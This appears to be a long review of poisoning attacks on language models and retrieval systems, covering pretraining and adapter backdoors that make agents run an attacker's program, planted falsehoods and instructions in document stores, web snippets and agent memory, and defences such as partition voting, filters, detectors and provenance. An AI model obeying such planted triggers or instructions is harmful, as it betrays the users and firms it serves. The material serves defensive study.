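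*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a far more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent that saw the trigger was meant to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean post-training data to turn the models into agents that work through a computer's command line.

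Hu and colleagues compared two triggers, a rare string and an ordinary one. The attacker would have to plant the rare string where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The ordinary string could already be in the target's own requests, so the attacker would not need to do anything after training. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent obeyed the backdoor at least once in 32 tries.

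| Model size | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training on clean data did not remove the backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable. The agents almost never ran the program when the trigger was absent, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

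The attack's success depended heavily on how the planted documents were worded. Some showed sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as technical notes. In the largest model, with the ordinary string, the prose documents led to the 92.7% success rate and the sample conversations to only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training can overwrite a pattern of replies more easily than a belief.

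This attack also needed far more documents than the gibberish backdoor. By the paper's ratio, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. In a single run with the rare string, cutting that number to 2,500, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed, lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. An attacker with access to millions of machines might find a 1.4% success rate sufficient, but 250 documents may not be enough to teach a model every behavior an attacker wants.

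Graf and colleagues found almost the opposite effect of model size. They planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted. At a poison rate of 0.1%, pretraining shifted this preference by 18.6 percentage points in a 65-million-parameter model and 19.0 points in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. After post-training, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger one.

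Both results can be right. The opinions had no trigger, so they influenced replies to ordinary questions. Post-training also covers such questions, but clean examples may never include a backdoor's trigger. The planted comments were also all question-and-answer pairs, which resemble the sample conversations that worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. These explanations are tentative because the studies used different models and measures.

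Attackers who can reach the post-training data need much less poisoned data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. Five poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 25% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change the output. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed one for classifiers, which are models that choose from a fixed list of answers. The developer divides the training data into parts that don't overlap and trains a separate model on each. The models then vote on each question, and the answer with the most votes is the output.

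Each planted document goes into one part, so it can influence only one model. The proof assumes the worst, that a single document gives the attacker full control of that model's vote. Moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up cuts the lead by two. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the votes for those two answers, *k* planted documents can't change the result as long as

*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1

If seven models vote 5 to 2 for an answer, one planted document cannot change the result, because changing one vote still leaves a majority of 4 to 3. Changing a second vote would make it 3 to 4 and reverse the result.

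To withstand 250 planted documents, an answer needs a lead of 2 × 250 + 1 = 501 votes. That takes at least 501 models even if they all agree, and more if they don't:

| Models | Vote | Lead | Planted documents withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 501 to 0 | 501 | 250 |
| 501 | 401 to 100 | 301 | 150 |
| 1,001 | 751 to 250 | 501 | 250 |
| 2,505 | 1,503 to 1,002 | 501 | 250 |

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without the poisoned data.

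The main difficulty is that each model sees little data. If the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest models were divided among 501 models, each would get about 519 million, less than a twentieth of what their smallest model received at the standard amount. Levine and Feizi's results show that the protection depends heavily on the task. For at least half of the test images, they could certify the answer against more than 500 planted images when the task was reading handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

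A general method that needs much less computation may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as its models learn as much as possible from their data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees while splitting the data into fewer parts, but only against attackers who change the labels on training examples.

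In generated text, each token affects all the later ones, so a guarantee for the fifth token is worthless if the attacker can change the second. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to sequences of tokens. It also distinguishes attacks that change an answer in any way from attacks that force a particular harmful one.

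Suppose 501 models vote on the first word of a payment instruction, and 300 choose "Pay" while 201 choose "Transfer". With a lead of 99 votes, "Pay" would still win after an attacker planted 49 examples, but 50 could change the result to "Transfer", which is also harmless. To make a harmful word with no votes win, the attacker would need to control 168 models, which could give that word 168 votes and leave "Pay" and "Transfer" with at most 167 each.

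In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, voting cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. They applied it to post-training data, where training many versions of a model is feasible. Every version must still run for each answer, which makes the system slow. The guarantee also covers only the data the developer divided, so it would not rule out a backdoor in a pretrained model that all the versions share.

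### Filtering, data records and detection

Filtering the training data takes far fewer resources, but a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues point out that their most effective documents were ordinary prose, with no odd strings or conversation format for a filter to find.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims, since a good rewrite keeps the meaning. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that can survive defences applied to the data itself.

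Records of where data came from can include a hash of each page, which shows whether the page has changed since someone added it to a collection. This defeats attackers who buy expired domains and change the pages on them, but a comment planted before the page was collected would still pass. Graf and colleagues suggest recording which parts of a page are comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time. Developers could take these steps without having to recognise false claims, but they would also discard a lot of useful text.

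Developers can also examine the finished model, but ordinary quality tests help little, as the medical study showed. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) did find in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that general quality falls as the poisoned share grows, but they used larger shares than targeted attacks need.

Specialised tests do better. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a method that looks for the task an attacker has poisoned. Over three runs, it detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models when given the task to check, and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When it had to find the task itself, it succeeded for 53 to 56 of the 108, but for only 11 or 12 of the 36 with the least poison. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in several fine-tuned models,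 including one designed to evade detection.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of the trigger phrase by examining a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. An attacker who knew the method and chose which weights to change could reduce the method's success to 0 of 16 models. Adaptive attacks had beaten the prompt injection detectors in the same way.

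Most of these tests used backdoors added by fine-tuning, and backdoors from pretraining may be harder to find. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted harmless language-switching triggers during pretraining. The results suggest that such backdoors can use the model's normal internal components, so a detector that looks for unusual internal activity could miss them. Even when a backdoor is found, it still has to be removed, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows an effective way to remove learned backdoors from models already in use.

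Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent does. A reference monitor that allows only approved commands would block the attacker's program whether the instruction to run it came from a web page or from training data. False medical advice involves no command to block, so Alber and colleagues checked the model's statements against a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relationships between medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of harmful content, but combining that figure with the study's overall accuracy score implies that about one in five flagged passages was harmless. The check also depends heavily on the database. Another one they tried contained only about 11% of the true relationships in their tests, so it would have flagged most correct statements as well.

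## Experiments on poisoned search results, document stores and memory

Alber and colleagues caught false medical claims by checking them against a database, which works only if nobody has tampered with the database. Many assistants look up facts in sources that outsiders can add to, such as a wiki, a shared folder or the web. An attacker who adds a page to one of these can mislead an assistant the same day.

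The planted text can be an instruction to the model or simply a false statement. Several experiments compare the two, and some defences stop one much better than the other.

### How retrieval chooses documents

A typical retrieval system has a document store, a retriever and a language model. The retriever turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It turns the question into a vector too and scores every document by its similarity to the question. One common score is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in the same positions in two vectors and adds up the results. The retriever then passes the *k* highest-scoring documents to the model, which uses them to answer.

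Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the clerk's question about the supplier's account number became (0.6, 0.8). If the supplier's contract is (0.8, 0.6), it scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A holiday rota at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. A planted page at (0.6, 0.8) scores 1.00 and ranks first. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The score measures how well a text matches the question and does not depend on who wrote the text or whether it is true.

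### Being retrieved and being believed

A planted text therefore works only if the retriever selects it and the model then bases its answer on it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition.

To make the model accept a false answer, the researchers had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words supporting it. They then checked that a model shown only this passage gave the false answer, and had GPT-4 try again if it didn't. This took fewer than three tries on average. They put the question itself at the start of the passage so that the retriever would treat the passage as a close match. An attacker with a copy of the retriever could instead tune the opening words with a gradient method.

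Their results on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, show that each part is needed:

| Planted text | Planted share of retrieved texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |
| Instruction to give the false answer, including the question | 73% | 62% |

The falsehood also succeeded more often than the instruction on the other two question sets: 99% to 93% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and 91% to 71% on MS-MARCO, which uses web pages. On Natural Questions, at least part of the gap arose because the retriever returned fewer of the instructions.

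Zou and colleagues tested an attack on three document stores, containing 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. They chose 100 questions for each store and planted five texts per question. The attacker couldn't see the store, query the model or examine the retriever, but knew the exact question. The attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across eight models, including GPT-4. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, it succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

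The size of the store offered little protection because a planted text competes only with the few documents closest to the question. The number of documents retrieved mattered more. The system retrieved five texts, as many as the attacker had planted, so the model often saw only planted texts. When the system retrieved more than five, the model also saw some genuine texts and the success rate fell. The attack was also less effective against an agent that could search repeatedly, succeeding 52% to 72% of the time.

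### Attacks with a single document

Some attackers can add only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presented CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one text per question. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) described a one-document attack that also works on questions that require combining several facts.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents the false answer as news. Its document acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that made it out of date, and claims that various institutions now endorse the new one. The attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time across three question sets and four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 22% to 46% for PoisonedRAG limited to one document.

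These tests used very small document stores. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed at most 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, one for each question. Planted texts made up 47% of the passages the system retrieved, although only one had been written for the question being asked. The success rate was lowest, at 61% to 63%, on MS-MARCO, which had the largest store, with 9,139 genuine passages.

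The success rate was also unstable. With the same model, retriever and question set, it was 88% in the main experiment and 71% in another. That gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack, which ranged from 0 to 11 percentage points, so the study can't establish which attack is strongest. It does show that a single poisoned document can be enough for an attack to succeed in a small store, and a firm's folder of supplier records may well be that small.

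### What a reranker stops

Many commercial systems add a reranker, a second model that processes the question together with each candidate document. This is slower than comparing vectors but measures relevance more accurately. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a retriever to find 100 candidates and a reranker to choose the best five. They trained the reranker only on ordinary questions and documents. They also appended the question to every candidate, so a planted text gained no advantage by repeating the question.

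The table shows attack success rates on 500 Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question and Llama 3 8B as the model.

| Planted text | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| False passage only | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| PoisonedRAG's question and false passage | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Falsehood written to suit rerankers | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| The same, tuned on the reranker itself | 82.2% | 72.2% |

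By the paper's retrieval score, the reranker let only about two of the 2,500 planted instructions reach the model, so most of the remaining 2.4% were probably ordinary mistakes that happened to match the attacker's answer. Unlike a confident false passage, an order to the model doesn't read like an answer to the question.

The last two rows are adaptive attacks. Yang and colleagues identified the kinds of text that rerankers score highly, such as a direct answer in an encyclopedic tone, and had a language model write falsehoods in that style. With access to the reranker, they also changed about 1% of the characters to raise each text's score. Even a single text of this kind succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO. Existing attacks had low success rates against the defence, but attacks designed for it did not, as was also the case for the defences that Nasr and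 colleagues broke.

### Attackers who know only part of the question

All these attackers knew the question in advance. An outsider could guess that a clerk will ask about a supplier's account number, but probably couldn't guess the exact words. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing the exact words matters. They used two document stores, one with 5,183 scientific documents and the other with 3,633 medical ones. For each question, they planted five texts that each contained some of its words, then counted how often at least one appeared in the top ten search results.

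In a set of 162 long scientific questions, two randomly chosen words made up about 20% of each question's useful search words. Texts containing those two words reached the top ten search results for 39.5% of the questions, and texts containing four words did so for 89.5%. Texts containing two words reached the top ten for 84.8% of the medical questions, but these questions were so short that two words often covered the whole question.

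Even when the planted texts were not believed, they did damage by pushing genuine documents down the list of results. When the attacker knew the whole scientific question, the share of questions with a relevant document in the top ten fell from 66.3% to 54.7%.

Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting documents that share too many words with the question. On the scientific questions, a strict version of this rule cut the reach of the four-word texts to 5.3%. It also lowered ranking quality when there was no attack, from 0.465 to 0.082 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because legitimate documents about a subject contain the same words as the question.

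The study tested only retrieval, so it doesn't show how many of these texts a model would have treated as true. Most of them had standard prompt injection text attached. When a modern neural retriever was given the full question, this attached text barely changed how often a planted document reached the top ten. Such a retriever may therefore return instructions and falsehoods about equally often, leaving a reranker or the model to tell them apart.

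### Research agents and pages anyone can edit

A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches and writes a long report from the results. An attacker can't predict the searches, but may not need to if the same pages keep appearing in the results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, May 2026) tested three open-source agents on 176 questions across 11 topics, using live Google results. Pages from sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of the addresses retrieved, and the same pages came up repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions.

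For each topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that came up most often in search results. Their software intercepted the results and added about 13 words to that page's snippet, so nothing false went onto the live web. The added words recommended an invented product or business and contained no instructions to the agent.

The two conditions appear here as two probabilities:

P(report names product) = P(agent receives altered snippet) × P(report names product, given that it does)

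Across the three agents, the altered snippet reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs named the product. For the agent called Co-STORM, the rates were 60.6% and 50.6%, so about 31% of all its reports named the product. The paper's abstract gives the 38% to 51% range as a share of all reports, but the detailed results match a share of only the reports from runs where the snippet reached the agent.

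Some false recommendations made it into reports more often than others. Depending on the agent, 67% to 100% of the reports exposed to an invented roadside assistance service named it, compared with at most 30% for an invented cryptocurrency. In a separate test of 460 questions about medical supplements, altering one page led Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues didn't attack commercial agents, since that would have meant planting text on real pages, but they did measure how often those agents cited user-written pages. Such pages supplied 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. Excluding them blocked the attack on the open-source agents but made the agents' reports worse. Simple filters did not reliably detect the planted text or its effects.

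### An agent's memory

An agent's long-term memory can work like a document store. The agent saves notes and later retrieves those that seem relevant to a new task. To plant a note, an attacker must also get it saved in the first place. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers can do this.

A memory attack called AgentPoison uses a trigger, as a backdoor does. Yang and colleagues describe attacks of this type as ones where a chosen pattern in the request activates the planted text, whatever else the request is about. Unlike a backdoor in a model's weights, the planted text can be deleted once someone finds it, but until then each new task gives the attacker another chance.

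A poisoned note in an AI system's memory can contain an instruction to copy invoices to an outside address, for example, or a false claim that a supplier has changed banks. The false claim may be harder to notice because a small memory may contain nothing that contradicts it.

### How realistic the tests were

| Study | What the system searched | Models that wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2.7 million to 21 million texts | Eight, including GPT-4 |
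| Lu and colleagues | 115 to 9,139 genuine passages in the main tests | Four, of 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Yang and colleagues | The stores supplied with three public question sets | Three in the main tests, of 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Sung and colleagues | 3,633 and 5,183 documents | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Live Google results | GPT-4o-mini |

The research-agent study used the most realistic source of documents, and PoisonedRAG used the largest fixed store. None of the five studies tested attacks on the leading models of 2026. Newer models may be harder to mislead, so the attacks might succeed less often against them than these studies reported, but a better model doesn't stop the retriever from returning a planted text.

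The choice of questions also affects the results. Most of these tests asked about public facts, many of which a strong model already knows, whereas it wouldn't already know a small supplier's account number.

### Filtering suspicious passages

Zou and colleagues tried several simple defenses against their attack. Removing duplicate texts had no effect. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%, since a reworded question still has a similar vector.

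In September 2026, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three filters between the retriever and the model:

- The grouping filter converts the retrieved passages into vectors with a different encoder, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
- The wording filter removes passages whose opening closely repeats the question.
- The consistency filter asks a language model for its own answer, without any documents, and removes passages that clearly contradict it unless they give evidence of a genuine change.

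By default, TRIS uses the grouping and wording filters and runs the consistency filter only when they disagree. Against PoisonedRAG's fixed attack, these two filters cut the success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Most of the reduction came from the wording filter, which on its own cut the rate to 4% on Natural Questions. An attacker can get around the wording filter by rewording the question at the start of the planted text, which hardly affects retrieval.

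| Attack on Natural Questions | No defence | Grouping and wording filters | All three filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, repeats the question | 67% | 3% | 9% |
| Rewords the question | 45% | 32% | 15% |
| Tuned on the retriever | About 74% | 53% | 28% |

The consistency filter helped against both adaptive attacks, though it added 16 to 19 seconds per question in the rewording test. It did slightly worse against the fixed attack because it sometimes removed genuine passages. These tests used 100 questions and GPT-3.5, and all the planted texts were falsehoods, so they don't show how well TRIS handles planted instructions.

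The consistency filter can't help when the model has no answer of its own. On ten questions about events that happened after the model was trained, it removed nothing, although the other two filters caught every planted text. ToxicRAG may be a harder case, because it invents events designed to look like evidence of a real change. Neither team tested ToxicRAG against the filter.

### Answering from each passage separately

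*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, a certified defence that, unlike a filter, doesn't have to recognise planted passages. In its simplest form, the model answers from each passage separately, or abstains, and the system takes a vote among the answers. A planted instruction or falsehood can then control only the answer from its own passage, so the guarantee covers both.

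Suppose the clerk asks which of two account numbers belongs to the supplier, and the system retrieves ten passages, *p* of them planted. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the votes from the honest passages for the leading answer and the runner-up. The planted passages can add at most *p* votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

*V*₁ − *V*₂ > *p*

In Deep Partition Aggregation, a planted document could switch a vote from the leading answer to its rival, cutting the lead by two. Here the count includes only the genuine passages left after the planted ones have displaced others, so each planted passage cuts the lead by one.

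If the model reads every honest passage correctly and none of them gives the wrong number, the correct answer gets one vote from each honest passage that contains it:

| Planted | Honest, with the answer | Honest, without it | Worst-case vote | Guaranteed correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 to 1 | No |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 to 3 | Yes |
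| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 to 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 to 3 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 to 5 | No |

If only one of nine genuine passages contains the account number, voting gives no guarantee against a single planted passage. Errors in genuine passages reduce the protection further. If three passages give the right number and two give an out-of-date one, a single planted passage that repeats the old number ties the vote at 3 to 3.

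Voting is harder when answers are free text, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords, at most once per passage, and has the model write a final answer from the common ones alone. If *n* passages give an answer, the short-answer tests kept a keyword that appeared in at least

min(0.2*n*, 3)

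of them. With ten answers the threshold is two, so one planted passage can't introduce a new keyword by itself. With five answers or fewer the threshold is at most one, and the attacker's keyword gets through.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten Google results per question and two models of 7 billion parameters. They could guarantee a correct answer against any single planted passage for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. When five of the ten passages were planted, they could not guarantee a correct answer to any question.

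Actual attacks with one planted passage did less damage than RobustRAG's guarantee allows for. On short-answer questions, RobustRAG cut the success rate of planted instructions from 66–97% to 5–15%, and that of planted falsehoods from 37–80% to 3–15%.

Yang and colleagues found much less protection when they tested RobustRAG against falsehoods they had tuned on a reranker. The attack's success rate fell only from 72.2% to 69.2%, and answering 100 questions took 25 minutes instead of about three. RobustRAG depends on the search step to keep planted passages few, but the attack had filled an average of 4.2 of the five places with planted passages, so they usually outnumbered the genuine ones before the voting began.

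It also counts passages rather than independent sources, so if six websites copy the same false report, the report gets six votes. For a small supplier's bank details, the supplier's own page may be the only genuine one on the web. One forged page would then tie the vote, and two would win it. Sung and colleagues point to a later system, ReliabilityRAG, that also uses signals of how reliable each document is. Other tools are designed to trace a wrong answer back to the document that caused it.

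## Tests of signatures, citations and tracing as records of origin

A reliable record of where each text came from would let a system like RobustRAG distinguish copies of one report from independent sources. Signatures can provide such a record for a file, but a language model rewords the claims it passes on, and the signature does not cover the new wording. Citations and tracing tools are meant to connect that wording to its source.

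### How signatures and content credentials work

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Software computes a hash of the file and combines it with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

RSA, a widely used method, works even with tiny numbers. Let *h* be the hash and *s* the signature, with a private key of 7 and a public key of 3:

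*s* = *h*^7 mod 33

*h* = *s*^3 mod 33

Here "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. If an article's hash is 4, its signature is 16, and checking the signature returns 4. If someone edits the article so that its hash becomes 5, the check still returns 4, so a reader can tell the article was changed. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

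The main standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its content credential is a signed statement that is usually stored in the file. According to C2PA, the statement can record when and where someone created the file, which tools edited it and whether AI was involved, and it includes a hash of the content. Most early uses were for still images, but the standard now supports almost any kind of media, including text.

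A public key doesn't show who owns it, so the signer also needs a certificate. A certificate authority checks the signer's identity and signs the certificate, which links that identity to the key. A higher authority vouches for the first one in the same way, and the chain ends at an authority that the checking software already trusts. Secure websites rely on the same system (C2PA, 2025).

A valid credential proves that someone signed with the named signer's key and that the file and the statement have not changed since. It does not prove that the content is true, and C2PA does not claim that it does.

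The named signer may not be the publisher either. According to IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news industry, only approved hardware and software can now sign a C2PA statement, so a newspaper that wants to vouch for an article needs a second certificate to add its own name. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers but does not judge the quality or truth of what they publish. It also advises publishers to remove earlier credentials before signing, since these may reveal a photographer's location. Readers must then trust the publisher about where a picture came from.

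All of this depends on the C2PA standard itself being secure. IPTC says recent versions have fixed the problems found in early ones, but independent security researchers concluded that the current specifications still fall short of C2PA's stated goals.

### What happens when a model summarises a signed article

Suppose a newspaper signs an article reporting that the clerk's supplier plans to open a second factory in May. An assistant summarises it as "The supplier is expanding." The summary is a new text with a different hash, so the newspaper's signature can't verify it. The check would fail in the same way if the assistant had written that the supplier was closing, so it can't distinguish an accurate summary from a false one.

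The company that runs the assistant could sign the summary, which would prove which system wrote it. A C2PA credential can also list the files used to make a new file, which are called its ingredients. The software checks each ingredient's credential when adding it and records the result. However, the new file doesn't usually contain the ingredient itself, so a reader can't repeat the whole check later. Even a complete record would show only that the assistant had used the article, so somebody would still have to compare the two. Trust labels inside an agent such as CaMeL have the same limit.

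Exact quotations make that comparison easier because software can check whether the quoted words appear in a signed article. A quotation can still mislead if the surrounding text changes its meaning.

### How often credentials reach the reader

Every month, IPTC checks the main photograph of up to 20 recent articles on each of several hundred news sites. On 1 November 2026, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found C2PA credentials in 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 sites, or about 40 images. It also looks for older kinds of embedded photo information, such as the photographer's name, and found none on 377 of the sites.

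IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports on 15 images from the July survey that had credentials. Thirteen had valid credentials, one had been changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six, more than any other signer, and four came from IPTC's own website.

The survey covers only the published page, so its results don't show whether a publisher removed a credential or never added one. Automatic resizing often strips such information from photographs. Publishers can fix the problem for ordinary photo credits, as *USA Today* did. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports that an earlier study found credits in none of the newspaper's images in 2019, while IPTC found them in 95% of its sample in 2026.

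Social media platforms remove credentials too, partly to protect users' privacy, as *C2PA Investigations* (2025) notes. LinkedIn displays a small symbol on images with valid credentials but strips the credential from the copy it shows, so a reader can't check that copy independently.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested whether platforms use this information to label AI-generated content. In March 2026 it posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. In Indicator's October 2025 test, the same five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts in total.

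Stripped credentials explain only some of these failures. Meta's generator did not seem to add C2PA credentials. It used an older kind of label, and IPTC found that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise it.

Invisible watermarks and stored fingerprints can reconnect an image with a lost credential, even after someone has cropped it or taken a screenshot, but they sometimes miss a match or produce a false one. They are also designed to recognise altered copies of a file, whereas a summary may share hardly any words with the article it summarises.

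### How accurate citations are when nobody is attacking

Citations can survive paraphrasing because the model attaches them to the new text. They can still be wrong in several ways, each of which needs a different check:

| Fault | What the reader finds | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing source | No citation, or a link to a page that never existed | Open the link |
| Wrong source | A real page that the claim did not come from, or one on another subject | Compare the publisher, date and subject |
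| Real source that does not support the claim | The right article, but without the claim | Read the relevant passage |

In February 2026, researchers asked each of six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reporting from six regional services. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the best three systems answered 94% to 96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, or about 4% of all answers, it answered from a different source on a similar subject.

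One question was about the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors, which a BBC Hindi article gave as 7%. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. This didn't match the article, though it may be a fair estimate. Average accuracy was 79.3% for the Hindi service and at least 88.9% for every other service. When chatbots found the right article, they almost always extracted the right answer.

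Giving the chatbots a list of choices made the test easier than ordinary use. Their accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when they had to answer without one. But the BBC blocks some AI companies from collecting its articles, which made the test harder. GPT-5 cited the BBC in only 0.2% of its answers, so it often had to rely on other outlets for a story the BBC had reported.

Missing sources remain common in longer reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) put the share of fabricated web addresses among citations at 3% to 13%. It also cites a separate evaluation in which the linked page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. That evaluation assumed that the links worked. The chance that a citation is sound is

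P(sound) = P(page exists) × P(page supports the claim, given that it exists)

Multiplying the worst figures gives about 68% (0.87 × 0.78), and multiplying the best gives about 91% (0.97 × 0.94). These bounds are rough because the figures come from different tests and systems.

Checking that a source exists doesn't show that it is relevant. *BizSage* (2026), a paper by the developers of a research agent, compared the citations in 20 literature surveys from each of several systems. A rival system, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five citations, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. The developers' own system invented none of its 894 citations.

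Two earlier studies found much higher error rates on other tasks. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools were wrong more than 60% of the time (Fortune, 2025), although an ordinary web search returned every article in its top three results, according to TechRound. DeepSeek credited 115 of the 200 excerpts to the wrong source, according to Techdirt's *Tow Center Study Again Shows “AI” Sucks At Conveying Accurate News*.

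In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers to news questions in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. One answer could have several problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

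The gap between these results and the Stanford figures doesn't measure progress, because identifying an article from an excerpt, choosing from a list of answers and satisfying a journalist are different tasks. In all the studies, finding and naming the right source was a major weakness. Better citations would not solve every problem, since a chatbot can accurately cite a propaganda site.

### Tracing a false answer to a document

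The operator of a retrieval system has the document store, so they can look for the planted text behind an answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) built RAGOrigin, which searches for such text after a user reports a wrong answer.

RAGOrigin ranks the documents by their similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five. It has a model answer from each group in turn and stops once half the groups tested have failed to produce the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen suspects out of millions. Each suspect text *u* then receives the score

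*R*(*u*) = [*E*(*u*) + *S*(*u*) + *G*(*u*)] / 3

where *E* is the similarity of its vector to the question's, *S* is how well the text helps a model predict the question, and *G* is how well it helps the model predict the wrong answer. The tool first puts all three on a common scale. The supplier's genuine contract may match a question about account numbers as well as a forged page does, but it does not make the forged number more likely, so its *G* is lower. Finally, a clustering program splits the suspects into two groups by score and flags the higher one.

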